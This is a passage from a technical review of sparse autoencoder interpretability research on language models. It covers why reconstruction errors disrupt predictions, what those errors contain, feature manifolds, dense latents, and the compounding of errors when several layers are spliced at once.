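The strongest objection is to using random errors as the baseline. Activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so on average only 1/768 of a random vector's squared length lies along any given direction. Most of a random error therefore probably lies along directions that have little effect on later layers.

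Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment with two more realistic kinds of error. One was the difference between two real activations from other tokens. The other was the difference between two artificial activations, drawn at random from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones, so that they vary most in the same directions. Lee and Heimersheim scaled both differences to the length of the SAE error.

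Lee and Heimersheim confirmed Gurnee's result for directions chosen uniformly at random, but with the new baselines the KL divergence was generally much closer to that of the SAE reconstruction. At layer 6 the two were nearly the same, for SAEs with a range of L0 values. Results at other layers varied considerably, and they don't explain why.

This helps explain the errors but does not make them less harmful. The new baselines move an activation along directions in which tokens differ, so an SAE that only matches them makes errors about as disruptive as real differences of the same size between tokens.

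### Do feature directions matter more to the model?

Another explanation is that an SAE may find the right directions but get their coefficients slightly wrong. A model with features in superposition has to suppress small amounts of interference between them while still responding to real features, so it might suppress an error spread thinly over thousands of directions but respond to one concentrated on a few features. The SAE's error would then change the model's predictions more than a random error of the same length. But this effect should be fairly consistent, which doesn't fit the wide spread that Gurnee found. An SAE may also miss some features altogether, which would leave large errors along directions the model uses.

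Lee and Heimersheim also pushed activations along single SAE features that were not active in the text. These perturbations always changed the predictions more than directions chosen uniformly at random did. Their effect was larger or smaller than that of the covariance-matched baseline, depending on the SAE. Features from sparser SAEs had stronger effects. Features from end-to-end SAEs did not have stronger effects than those of ordinary SAEs, which was surprising given how end-to-end SAEs are trained.

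Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, designed a sharper test. They turned an activation at layer 2 gradually towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, until the activation near the end of the model had changed by a set amount. They then did the same for mixtures of two directions and fitted the equation

(s₁/t₁)ᵖ + (s₂/t₂)ᵖ = 1

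Here t₁ and t₂ are the pushes needed along each direction alone, and s₁ and s₂ are the two parts of a mixed push that is just large enough. If p is 2, a mixture works as well as a single direction, after allowing for how sensitive the model is to each. If p is above 2, the mixture needs a larger push, so the model responds more strongly to the individual directions than to a mixture of them.

In Gemma 2 9B, p averaged 2.28 for the most active SAE features and 2.42 for directions that the researchers built from pairs of prompts differing in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Random directions and principal components gave 2.03. Averages of differences between unrelated activations gave 2.05, so following the shape of the data does not by itself explain the higher average for SAE features.

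The preference is small, since with p at 2.28 an equal mixture needs a push only about 4% larger than a single direction does. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim expect the model's true features to give a higher p. In a toy network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 along the true directions but 2.3 to 2.6 along directions that had a cosine of about 0.8 with them.

The result for concept directions held in five other models, including Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but the SAE features came only from Gemma 2 9B. The experiment also perturbs activations along chosen directions rather than measuring the errors SAEs make. It supports the idea that SAE features are special to the model, but it doesn't show how large Gurnee's ratio would be in newer models.

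### Stable regions around real activations

When researchers gradually push a real activation in some direction, the outputs of later layers often change little at first and then sharply. The initial range, where little changes, is called an activation plateau. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, used these plateaus to test whether a sum of SAE features behaves like a real activation.

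They made synthetic activations by taking the active features of a real one and swapping them for others. In the simpler version, each replacement fired about as often as the original. In the more careful version, the replacements also had roughly the same cosines with the strongest feature. They then pushed real activations at layer 1 towards different targets, in 100 steps of length 0.5, and recorded the step at which the final layer was changing fastest:

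| Target | Average step |
|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41.1 |
| Synthetic, with matched frequencies and cosines | 43.5 |
| Synthetic, with matched frequencies only | 49.6 |
| Random, with the mean and covariance of real activations | 52.5 |

The model thus responded to the more careful synthetic activations almost as it did to real ones. But when Giglemiani and colleagues moved outwards from the synthetic activations, they found weaker plateaus than around real activations. For the careful version, the plateaus were similar to those around random points, and for the simple version they were weaker still. Reconstruction error contributed very little to the difference. The synthetic activations therefore probably miss something about how features combine, such as which ones occur together, which the list of directions alone does not capture.

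The experiment covered one layer of GPT-2 small. It measured distances between activations because KL divergence can by itself produce a flat start followed by a sharp rise, even when the activation is perturbed just before the unembedding.

Newer models show a similar difference between real and artificial activations. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. The researchers moved along a circle from one activation to another and measured how fast the output of a later layer changed. Between two real activations there was a barrier, a stretch where the output changed unusually quickly. There was typically no such barrier between two artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. Given one pair of each kind, choosing the pair with the higher barrier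 would identify the real pair 94% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the model.

Even covariance-matched vectors are therefore imperfect substitutes for real activations. Finlayson and colleagues also found that artificial activations behaved increasingly like real ones as they passed through further layers, which suggests that the model partly corrects them. They did not test SAE reconstructions, but if the model partly corrects those too, that would help explain why sizeable reconstruction errors often raise the loss only slightly.

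### Adapting the model to its dictionary

Chen, Engels and Tegmark try to reduce the damage from splicing by adapting the model to a fixed SAE, whereas most other attempts improve the SAE. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B, so that Wx becomes Wx + ABx. They train only A and B, which takes far less computation than retraining W. The training minimises the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the adapted model with the SAE spliced in.

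With Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2 models, 15 million tokens of LoRA training closed 30% to 55% of the gap in loss across the sparsities, dictionary sizes and layers tested in the 2B model. The remaining gaps were between 0.01 and 0.17 nats. Loss fell on average but rose on 37% of tokens. For TopK SAEs, LoRA reached the same loss as end-to-end training 3 to 20 times faster on Gemma 2 2B and 2 to 10 times faster on Llama 3.2 1B, although end-to-end training eventually reached a lower loss on the Llama model.

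The effect on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, was more modest:

| Model | Original | With SAE | With SAE and LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.3% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0% | 64.2% | 65.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72.1% | 70.9% | 71.3% |

In the Gemma Scope experiments, Chen and colleagues adapted only the layers after the SAE. Those layers receive only the reconstruction, so they could not have recovered information that the SAE had removed. Part of the usual loss in prediction quality must therefore come from later layers incorrectly processing information that the reconstruction still contains. The correction also seems fairly simple, since adapting just the first layer after the SAE gave 88% of the improvement. Adaptation moved the spliced model's later activations slightly closer to the original ones, so there was no sign that the model was computing its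 predictions by a different route, which was Braun and colleagues' concern.

But LoRA changes the model that researchers set out to explain. A low loss after adaptation shows that a slightly different model can use the SAE's features. The loss before adaptation still measures how well the original model can use them.

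## What is in the part of the activation that the dictionary misses?

Gao and colleagues found that the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂, levelled off above zero as their dictionaries grew. They suspected that activations have a denser, noise-like component that sparse features can't describe. If the error consisted only of features too rare for the dictionary to have learned, a large enough dictionary would remove it.

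### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of the error a single matrix could predict from the activation. They fitted

e ≈ Bx

with the same matrix B for every token. The prediction Bx is the linear error, and the remainder, e − Bx, is the nonlinear error.

Suppose a dictionary has no direction for the second coordinate, so it reconstructs (a, b) as (a, 0). The error is (0, b), which a matrix can compute exactly from the activation by setting the first coordinate to zero. Now suppose the dictionary has the right direction, but the encoder sets any coefficient below 2 to zero. An activation of length 1 along that direction has an error of length 1, while one of length 3 has no error. No matrix can predict both errors, because tripling a matrix's input triples its output.

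Engels and colleagues used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations, fitted B on 150,000 of them and tested it on the rest. They left out the first 200 tokens of each text, which are easier to reconstruct. The matrix explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and about half in a typical case. (Massive activations can make the whole error look small, but these are shares of the error itself.)

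Shrinkage can't explain most of the linear error. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10% too short, but if B only restored the missing length, the linear error would point in the same direction as the activation. The cosine between them was only about 0.5.

A second regression predicted the squared length of the error from a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. It usually explained 70% to 95% of the variance, but less in the first and last few layers. We would expect this if the error contained many unlearned features at nearly right angles to each other. Each feature present would add a typical amount to the squared length, and a weighted sum can add up those amounts. Larger SAEs also had large errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

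### What the two parts seem to contain

At the middle layers of both Gemma models, larger dictionaries with the same L0 (the average number of active features per token) had less linear error but about the same amount of nonlinear error. At the other layers that Engels and colleagues checked, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with dictionary size, though they had few SAEs to compare. Raising L0 reduced the nonlinear error more clearly. The linear error seemed to approach a floor above zero.

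One hypothesis is that the error has three parts: features the dictionary has not learned, a dense component of the activation, and mistakes the SAE introduces by getting directions or coefficients slightly wrong. Under this hypothesis, the linear error is mostly unlearned features and the dense component, while the nonlinear error is mostly the SAE's mistakes. This would explain why only the linear error shrinks as the dictionary learns more features.

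The account was tested by training new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear error from one Gemma SAE, for which the two kinds of error were about equally large. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. Both differences are in the expected direction but small.

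They also built artificial activations from known SAE features and added noise either to the activation, to imitate a dense component, or to the reconstruction, to imitate errors introduced by the SAE. Their estimates of the two components correlated with the noise at 0.98 and 0.90. But a similar check using sums of random vectors failed even without noise, so the method may depend on how real features are arranged.

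*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports the idea that unlearned features make up some of the linear error. SAEs trained on Gemma 2 9B's activations on clinical text alone left a smaller error than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, and less of that error was linearly predictable. A dictionary limited to one subject can presumably include features that don't fit in a general one.

The nonlinear error also affects the model's loss. When Engels and colleagues added either kind of error back to the reconstruction before splicing it into Gemma 2 9B, the loss recovered roughly in proportion to the amount added. The linear error may have helped slightly more than its size would suggest.

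### Two attempts at a repair

An SAE's encoder selects features in a single pass, so it may select them badly. Engels and colleagues replaced it with gradient pursuit, a slower method that searches step by step for a good set of features for each activation, while keeping the dictionary and the number of active features the same. Total FVU fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. Better coefficients therefore don't seem to be enough to remove this error, which may come from the directions themselves or the limit on active features.

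The second attempt used the Gemma Scope SAEs for the incoming stream, the attention update and the MLP update. Linear regressions from their reconstructions predicted 6–10% of the total error in the layer's output and 4–14% of its nonlinear error. The output's own reconstruction, x̂, predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, partly because that error is defined as x − x̂ − Bx, which includes x̂.

### Do the errors have a function?

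Restoring the error improves predictions, but that doesn't show what information the error contains. Researchers investigated this in Gemma 2 2B with prompts such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb must agree with "girls". They replaced the last token's residual-stream errors with their averages in every layer except the last two, then measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb form remained. The intact model scores 1, and a model with every feature and error set to its average scores 0.

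The score fell to 0.13. It rose to about 0.8 when the 25 most important features in each of layers 18 and 19 were also restored to their original values. Much of the errors' influence therefore seems to pass through features that later dictionaries contain. The errors might hold intermediate steps in computing those features, or features that the earlier dictionaries missed. Alternatively, averaging the errors may give later layers unusual inputs that they process badly. The experiment didn't separate linear from nonlinear error, which would have helped distinguish these explanations.

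In a related experiment, linear classifiers trained on the errors were no more accurate at detecting properties of a text than classifiers trained on the full activations when both were trained with ordinary logistic regression. The classifiers trained on the errors had seemed more accurate at first, but that advantage probably came from a poorly tuned training method.

The size of the error also poorly predicts how an SAE's features behave in combination. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tests how well the effects of single features predict their joint effect, using six SAEs at one site in Gemma 3 1B and three tasks. The rank correlation between FVU and mistakes about the sign of the joint effect was between −0.11 and −0.01, so prompts with worse reconstructions did not have more mistakes. The mistakes correlated much more strongly, at 0.27 to 0.43,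 with a measure of how badly the separate effects account for the joint effect.

### Equal errors can lose different information

Two reconstructions can have errors of the same size and still preserve different information. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves this for linear readouts, which are weighted sums of an activation's coordinates that predict some property of the text. Deshpande uses ridge regression, which penalises large weights, to fit each readout once on the activations and once on the reconstructions. The distortion is the squared difference between the two sets of predictions.

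The proof needs only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Reconstruction A returns (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), while reconstruction B returns (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Both have a total squared error of 0.25 and use one feature per activation. We then fit a separate readout to the original activations and to each reconstruction, with a penalty of 0.5 and targets of 1 for the first activation and 0 for the second. The prediction for the first activation is 0.5 from the original and from B, but 0.69 from A. If we swap the targets, A matches the original and B doesn't.

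This example is mild, because both readouts would be perfect without the penalty. In a harsher example, we keep only one coordinate of each of the four activations (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The squared error is the same whichever coordinate we keep, but the discarded one cannot be recovered at all.

Deshpande therefore changes what the SAE learns to minimise. Let the rows of X be a group of n activations, and let X̂ hold their reconstructions. The matrix

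K_X = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ

turns any list of targets into the predictions of the best ridge readout with penalty λ. The new objective is

α‖X − X̂‖² / ‖X‖² + γ‖(K_X − K_X̂)Y‖² / ‖K_X Y‖²

together with the usual limit on active features. The first term is the relative squared error. The second measures the distortion for randomly drawn targets Y, so training needs no labelled data. The numbers α and γ set the weight of each term.

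Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs at one layer of GPT-2 small, with 16,384 directions and about 32 active features per token. The two SAEs in each pair differed only in their training objective. The new objective reduced readout distortion by 10.6% to 11.4%, but reduced squared error by only 0.06% to 0.31%. It preserved 67–69% of random readouts clearly better and 9–10% clearly worse.

When spliced into the model, the new SAEs also gave a 1–3% lower KL divergence on ordinary text. But the model's accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower than with the ordinary SAEs on indirect object identification, a standard test in which it has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. In a single pair of SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, classifiers that could use only five features were very slightly worse with the new SAE. Preserving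 more information in the reconstruction evidently doesn't guarantee that the model can use it, or that single features become more meaningful.

### Why perfect readouts are not enough

The objective has to keep the squared-error term because rotating the activations can leave the output of every refitted readout unchanged. Deshpande proves that the distortion is zero for all targets exactly when the reconstructions have the same dot products with one another as the original activations. Rotating every activation by the same matrix Q satisfies this condition. A readout with weights w can be refitted with weights Qw, which gives the same output because (Qw) · (Qx) = w · x.

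The model's later layers are not refitted, so they still use the weights they learned on x. Rotating each pair of coordinates by 90 degrees would cause zero readout distortion but would probably make the model's predictions useless. Refitted readouts therefore test whether information is still present, but splicing is needed to test whether the existing model can use it.

### Shapes that need several directions

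Some structure, such as the circle of weekdays, may be hard to describe with single directions however well we train the dictionary. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found other examples in Llama 3.1 8B, including colours, years, ages and temperatures. They call these shapes manifolds, meaning smooth curves or surfaces in activation space, though they admit they are partly hoping that the term fits. Colours, for example, lie on a bowl-shaped surface where hue changes around the bowl and lightness also varies.

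The shapes also affect the model's behaviour. When Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved activations from the centre of the "Wednesday" group to the centre of the "Thursday" group, the probabilities of related answers changed smoothly. We would have no reason to expect this if the model represented the seven days as unrelated directions.

An SAE can cover a shape with many directions, one for each small region, much as short straight lines can approximate a curve. This is called tiling. Seven directions are enough to give each day of the week its own feature, but this description leaves out the order of the days.

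Tiling is less efficient for a continuous shape. Take a circle of radius 1, and four directions pointing right, up, left and down. Two active features can reproduce any point exactly. The point (0.6, 0.8), for instance, is 0.6 of "right" plus 0.8 of "up". Bhalla and colleagues call this capture, because a small, fixed group of directions accounts for the whole shape. If only one feature may be active, we need many more directions, and some error always remains between them:

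| Evenly spaced directions | Largest relative error with one active feature |
|---|---|
| 8 | 38% |
| 24 | 13% |
| 100 | 3% |

Halving the error takes about twice as many directions on a circle and about four times as many on a surface such as a sphere. Most of the error is also nonlinear, because the encoder selects different directions in different regions. With eight directions, the best matrix could predict only 5% of the error's variance. Tiled shapes may therefore contribute to the nonlinear error in real SAEs, although Engels and colleagues did not test this.

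### What tiling costs

SAE training can favour tiling even when a few directions would be enough. Reproducing the point halfway between "right" and "up" takes a coefficient of 0.71 on each of those two directions, a total of 1.41. A single direction pointing at it needs a coefficient of 1, so its L1 penalty is lower. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs on a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly until the dictionary had dozens of directions.

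Tiling common shapes could leave too few directions for everything else. A direction added to a common shape reduces the error a little on many tokens, while a direction for a rare feature reduces it a lot on few tokens. If finer tiling continues to help for long enough, a large dictionary reduces error most by putting most of its directions into common shapes. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a single common shape took up so many of a dictionary's 100 million directions that the dictionary captured only 3 million distinct features.

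The paper doesn't establish whether this happens in real models. Its simulation assumes that the benefit of finer tiling falls slowly, but in some of its experiments the benefit fell quickly. When the points varied in distance from the centre, instead of all lying on the circle, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra directions early on. Activations may well vary in this way, in which case tiling would use up few directions.

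Bhalla and colleagues tested five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B. For each shape, they picked the most useful features one at a time and measured how much of the shape the group could reconstruct. Reconstruction kept improving well beyond the number of features needed to span the shape's space. The SAEs had spread each shape over many partly redundant features, which they call dilution, instead of capturing it with a small group or dividing it neatly into regions.

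Single features are then hard to interpret. Some features for calendar years fired on a particular final digit, while others responded to the decade. You can't tell from either kind that the years form a continuous curve. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this could explain several known problems with SAEs. Changing one feature may push the activation off the curve instead of along it, which would make steering unreliable. There are also many equally good ways to tile a curve with features, so SAEs trained from different random seeds may learn different ones.

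One can try to reassemble the shapes afterwards by grouping their features. Cosine similarity between feature directions did not identify the right groups, because features that cover different parts of a shape can point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues had more success grouping features by which ones tend to fire together and which tend not to. They recovered the groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. They still consider the method a workaround, because features that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

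### Features that are almost always active

A model may also need some information at nearly every token, such as the token's position in the sentence. Sparse dictionary learning is poorly suited to this information because it assumes that each feature is rarely active. SAEs still learn some dense features, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, and many researchers suspected that these were artifacts of training.

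Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this at a late layer of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the part of each activation that lay in the space spanned by the dense features, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense features. Doing the same with an equal number of ordinary features didn't have this effect. The dense features therefore seem to reflect something in the model's activations.

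Many of the features that are active on most tokens came in pairs pointing in opposite directions. An SAE's coefficients can't be negative, so it needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, whereas a single ordinary coordinate could represent it. One of the two features will be active on most tokens.

Some dense features had recognisable roles. Several tracked the position in a sentence, paragraph or text, and others distinguished nouns, verbs and other content words from words like "the". Near the end of the model, some raised the scores of all tokens starting with a particular letter. One pair affected how confident the model was in its next prediction. When Sun and colleagues held RMSNorm's scaling factor fixed, removing the pair changed confidence much less, so the model probably uses the pair's direction to control the length of the stream before normalisation.

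Another group of features changed meaning from text to text. In one text, a pair separated facts about a casino from a search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference. When Sun and colleagues steered the model with such pairs, the output often shifted towards the topic the feature had marked in that text. A label based on examples from many texts would not capture these text-specific meanings.

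Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones. Their results still count against penalising dense features until they disappear, as the training of Gemma Scope 2 can do. If those features carry real information, the SAE must spread it over other features or leave it in the error. Sun and colleagues, like Engels and colleagues, suggest giving the SAE a separate dense part for such information. The bypass that Delisle and Tan used for massive activations is a simple version of this with a single dense direction.

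## What happens when several layers are re-expressed at once?

To follow a computation through a model in terms of features, we have to re-express several layers, and the reconstruction errors interact. Suppose we splice in reconstructions at layers 10 and 20. The layers in between compute their updates from the layer 10 reconstruction, so its error affects everything they add. The SAE at layer 20 was trained only on activations from the original model, but it now has to encode one that the original model would not have produced.

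A small error from an earlier layer can grow when a later encoder applies its threshold. Suppose a feature at layer 20 has a threshold of 2 and should have a coefficient of 2.1. If the earlier error lowers its score by 0.2, the encoder sets the coefficient to zero, and an error of 0.2 becomes an error of 2.1. The encoder can also remove errors, since an error of 0.2 along an inactive feature falls below the threshold and is set to zero. This makes the combined effect hard to predict from tests on single layers.

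Re-expressing several layers at once can severely damage a model's predictions. Chen and colleagues spliced several Llama Scope SAEs into Llama 3.1 8B at once, each with about 50 active features per token. The loss was 3.55 nats with three SAEs (layers 10, 20 and 30), almost 10 with five, and 7.83 with seven (every fourth layer from 4 to 28). The loss with five is worse than that from ignoring the context and guessing each token by its overall frequency. Surprisingly, five SAEs did more harm than seven, but the two sets share only layers 12 and 24, so the choice of layers may matter as much as their number.

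Low-rank adaptation reduced the loss to 2.45 with three SAEs and 2.78 with seven. The adaptation covered every layer, including those before the SAEs, so training could also change the activations to suit the dictionaries. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the original reconstructions contained the missing information. Researchers who trace features through an unmodified model often add each SAE's reconstruction error back in to avoid the increase in loss that the SAEs cause.

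### Modelling only what is new at each layer

Much of the stream at layer 20 was already there at layer 10, so separately trained dictionaries describe the same content twice. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, train each dictionary only on what the previous selected layer doesn't predict. (The name is short for residualized sparse autoencoder.) For each pair of neighbouring selected layers, they use linear regression to fit a matrix A and an offset c:

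h_later ≈ A h_earlier + c

The first dictionary reconstructs the activation itself. Each later one reconstructs only the remainder, r = h_later − (A h_earlier + c). To recover the full activation, they apply the fitted map to the earlier layer's reconstruction and add the reconstructed remainder:

ĥ_later = A ĥ_earlier + c + r̂

For example, let A double every coordinate and let c be zero. If the earlier activation is (10, 0) and the later one is (20, 3), the remainder is (0, 3). Suppose we replace the earlier activation with a slightly wrong reconstruction, (9.8, 0). If the layers in between double it and add the same (0, 3), the later activation becomes (19.6, 3). An ordinary SAE has to encode this vector instead of (20, 3). A ReSAE first subtracts A ĥ_earlier, which is (19.6, 0), and encodes the remaining (0, 3), as in training. The earlier error stays in the stream but doesn't change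 the later encoder's input. Real layers aren't linear, so in practice the subtraction removes only part of the error's effect on that input.

Poduval and colleagues tested the method on four layers of Pythia 1.4B and on sets of four, five and seven layers of Gemma 2 9B, using BatchTopK dictionaries with 65,536 directions each. In Pythia, with 40 to 320 active features per dictionary, ReSAEs explained 78–86% of the variance in the original activations, compared with 82–90% for ordinary SAEs. But in Gemma, with 160 active features per dictionary, ReSAEs did less damage to the predictions. Splicing at all the selected layers in one pass raised the loss by 0.74 to 1.09 nats with ReSAEs and by 1.59 to 2.37 nats with ordinary SAEs, depending on the spacing of the layers.

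Even the smaller rise is large, and nearly all of it came from errors passed between layers. When every ReSAE instead encoded activations from an unmodified run of the model, the rise was only 0.03 to 0.06 nats. In Pythia, the same test with 320 features gave a loss of 2.40, compared with 2.26 for the intact model. When Poduval and colleagues spliced Pythia's four layers in one pass, ReSAEs did better than ordinary SAEs at 160 and 320 features but worse at the sparsest settings. The researchers suggest that a very sparse code misses too much of the remainder, which the fitted map cannot restore.

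ReSAEs explain less variance than ordinary SAEs but preserve the predictions better. Poduval and colleagues argue that this is because variance gives a lot of weight to content the stream merely carries forward, while ReSAEs use their features to represent what each layer adds. In support of this, directions within the ReSAE dictionaries overlapped less than those in ordinary SAEs. With 80 active features in Pythia, the average cosine between a direction and its nearest neighbour was 0.189 for ReSAEs and 0.222 for ordinary SAEs.

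Another reason may be that ReSAEs use more features in total. The layers after the last splice receive only the last reconstruction. With an ordinary SAE and 160 active features, that reconstruction is a sum of about 160 directions. With ReSAEs at four layers, it also includes the features of the three earlier dictionaries, carried forward by the fitted maps, which brings the total to about 640 directions. A fairer comparison would use the same total number of features for both reconstructions.

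Poduval and colleagues also checked whether the damage from separate splices adds up, by subtracting the sum of the single-layer rises in loss from the joint rise. For ordinary SAEs in Pythia the difference was well below zero, especially with few active features, so splicing all four layers together raised the loss by less than the sum. This is not very surprising, because each splice overwrites the results of earlier ones, and the loss has less room to rise when the model already predicts badly. For ReSAEs with 80 or more features the difference was much closer to zero, which makes their joint effect easier to predict from single layers.

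In Gemma, the best of these features classified texts on its own with 84.0% accuracy, compared with 78.6% for the best feature from ordinary SAEs. But in Pythia, ordinary SAEs were usually better for removing a misleading cue from a classifier without harming the rest of what it had learned.

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, link the layers more directly. At each layer, they encode the activation into 32 features and decode these into a prediction of the next layer's activation. They train this prediction to give the same features as the true activation when passed through the next layer's encoder, working backwards from the last layer to the first.

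Inserting these predictors at every layer of GPT-2 Large raised perplexity by 6.8%. The increase was 8.4% when Kaneko and colleagues trained the same predictors to match the next activation instead of its features. Both increases are much smaller than the losses in Llama. Kaneko and colleagues caution that the figures describe the starting point for their steering experiments and don't measure how faithful a full chain of predictors would be.

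### Can one dictionary serve every layer?

If a feature kept its direction throughout the residual stream, a single dictionary could describe all layers, and we could watch each feature switch on and off from layer to layer. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* by training one SAE on the activations from every layer, treating each layer's activation as a separate example. They had reason to expect it to work because, in six Pythia models, each token's activations at adjacent layers were relatively similar, and more so in larger models. They measured similarity as the cosine between activations after subtracting each layer's mean.

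The shared dictionary reconstructed each layer about as well as a dictionary trained for that layer alone. This was not because any dictionary would do. The table gives the rise in loss, in nats, after splicing at one layer of Pythia 70M, with 32 active features:

| Layer | SAE trained on this layer | SAE trained on the layer before | Multi-layer SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.30 | 0.23 |
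| 2 | 0.54 | 2.31 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.87 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 1.66 | 0.43 |

A dictionary trained on one layer does badly even on the next layer, although the activations are similar. The multi-layer SAE does well because it was trained on every layer. It did much worse in Gemma 2 2B, where the average rise was 1.48 nats even after extra training. These tests spliced only one layer at a time, so they don't show whether sharing a dictionary would reduce how much errors compound across layers.

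Lawson and colleagues expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on in every later layer. To test this, they measured how widely each feature's activity spread across layers, both over all tokens and within single tokens. Suppose a feature fires only at layer 2 on one token and only at layer 8 on another. The variance of its layer number is 9 over the two tokens but 0 within each token. If the feature fired equally at both layers on both tokens, the variance within each token would also be 9.

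Real features behaved more like the first case. Across tokens, a typical feature's variance was 54–88% of the variance for all features combined, so most features were not tied to one layer. But only about 1–10% of a feature's variance occurred within single tokens. For any one token, a feature was usually active at one layer or a narrow range of layers, which differed from token to token.

One possible explanation is that the same information has different directions at different layers. Lawson and colleagues tested this with the tuned lens, which learns a linear map and an offset for each layer so that the model's final unembedding can turn that layer's activations into predictions. They applied each layer's map before encoding and reversed it after decoding. This should have made features more widely shared, but the first share fell to 37–41%. The maps did help in one respect, by increasing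 the spread within single tokens.

The effect on predictions was just as mixed. In Pythia 70M the increase in loss shrank from 0.57 to 0.27 nats, though KL divergence didn't fall. In Pythia 410M the increase doubled, from 0.41 to 0.83 nats. In Pythia 160M the loss was slightly lower than the original model's, so the predictions had still changed.

Kaneko and colleagues tried a partly shared version, with one encoder for all layers but a separate decoder for each. Its KL divergence averaged 0.097 over eight models, the highest of the eight methods they compared. Separate SAEs averaged 0.089, which is only modestly lower. Sharing the encoder brought no benefit, and features at adjacent layers predicted each other less well than those of separately trained SAEs.

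### Matching the features of separate dictionaries

Instead of sharing a dictionary, one can train a separate one for each layer and work out which features correspond. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, do this with a method called SAE Match. It pairs every feature at one layer with exactly one feature at the next, choosing the permutation π that minimises

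Σᵢ ‖wᵢ − v_π(i)‖²

where wᵢ holds the weights of feature i in the first SAE and v_π(i) those of its partner in the second. The method needs only the SAEs' weights and no text.

Balagansky and colleagues match SAEs from Gemma Scope, which use JumpReLU and have thresholds that grow with the length of the activations from layer to layer. They therefore fold the thresholds into the weights before matching. If a feature has a threshold of 2, they halve its encoder row and bias and double its decoder direction. The threshold becomes 1 and the reconstruction stays the same, but the decoder direction's length now reflects the typical size of the feature's contribution. The matches scored better with folding than without when a language model was used to compare descriptions of the paired features.

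In Gemma 2 2B, almost none of the pairs in the first layers were judged to have the same meaning. The share rose after layer 10, and from there features remained recognisably similar for about five layers. The low share in early layers may be partly an artefact of the SAEs, whose average L0 fell from 141 at layer 2 to 59 at layer 3, then rose to 125 at layer 4. Choosing SAEs with more similar L0 values improved the predictions of the next layer's activations.

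Balagansky and colleagues then used the matches to replace a layer. They encoded the activation entering the layer, assigned each coefficient to the matching feature at the next layer, and decoded with the next layer's dictionary, without running the layer. After layer 10, this raised the loss only slightly. However, skipping a late layer often does little harm anyway, so they also tried two simpler replacements. The first was ordinary splicing, in which every layer still runs. The second skipped the layer and passed on the reconstruction of the earlier activation without matching features.

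At layers 20 and 21, with SAEs at five levels of sparsity, matching raised the loss more than either alternative. Across the whole model, it was worse than the unmatched reconstruction at early layers and only caught up at later ones. Translating features into the next layer's dictionary therefore gave no clear advantage over leaving them unchanged. This makes sense because a permutation only relabels coefficients and cannot supply anything the skipped layer would have added. A trained predictor can do better. In Kaneko and colleagues' tests on eight models, copying an activation forward in place of a layer gave an average KL divergence of 0.208, while their method gave 0.048.

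The matches may still help trace what persists. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares written descriptions of matched features at layers 5 and 6. The descriptions had an average similarity of 0.68 for pairs with very similar directions and 0.16 for pairs with dissimilar ones. But most of the strongly persistent features recorded a single token, such as the name "Scott", and we would expect the stream to carry that kind of information unchanged.

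A one-to-one matching also pairs every feature with a partner, even a feature that has just appeared. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, instead let several features share a predecessor. For each feature in a layer's output, they find the direction with the highest cosine similarity in each of the incoming stream, the attention update and the MLP update. A close match only in the MLP update, for instance, suggests that the MLP block created the feature.

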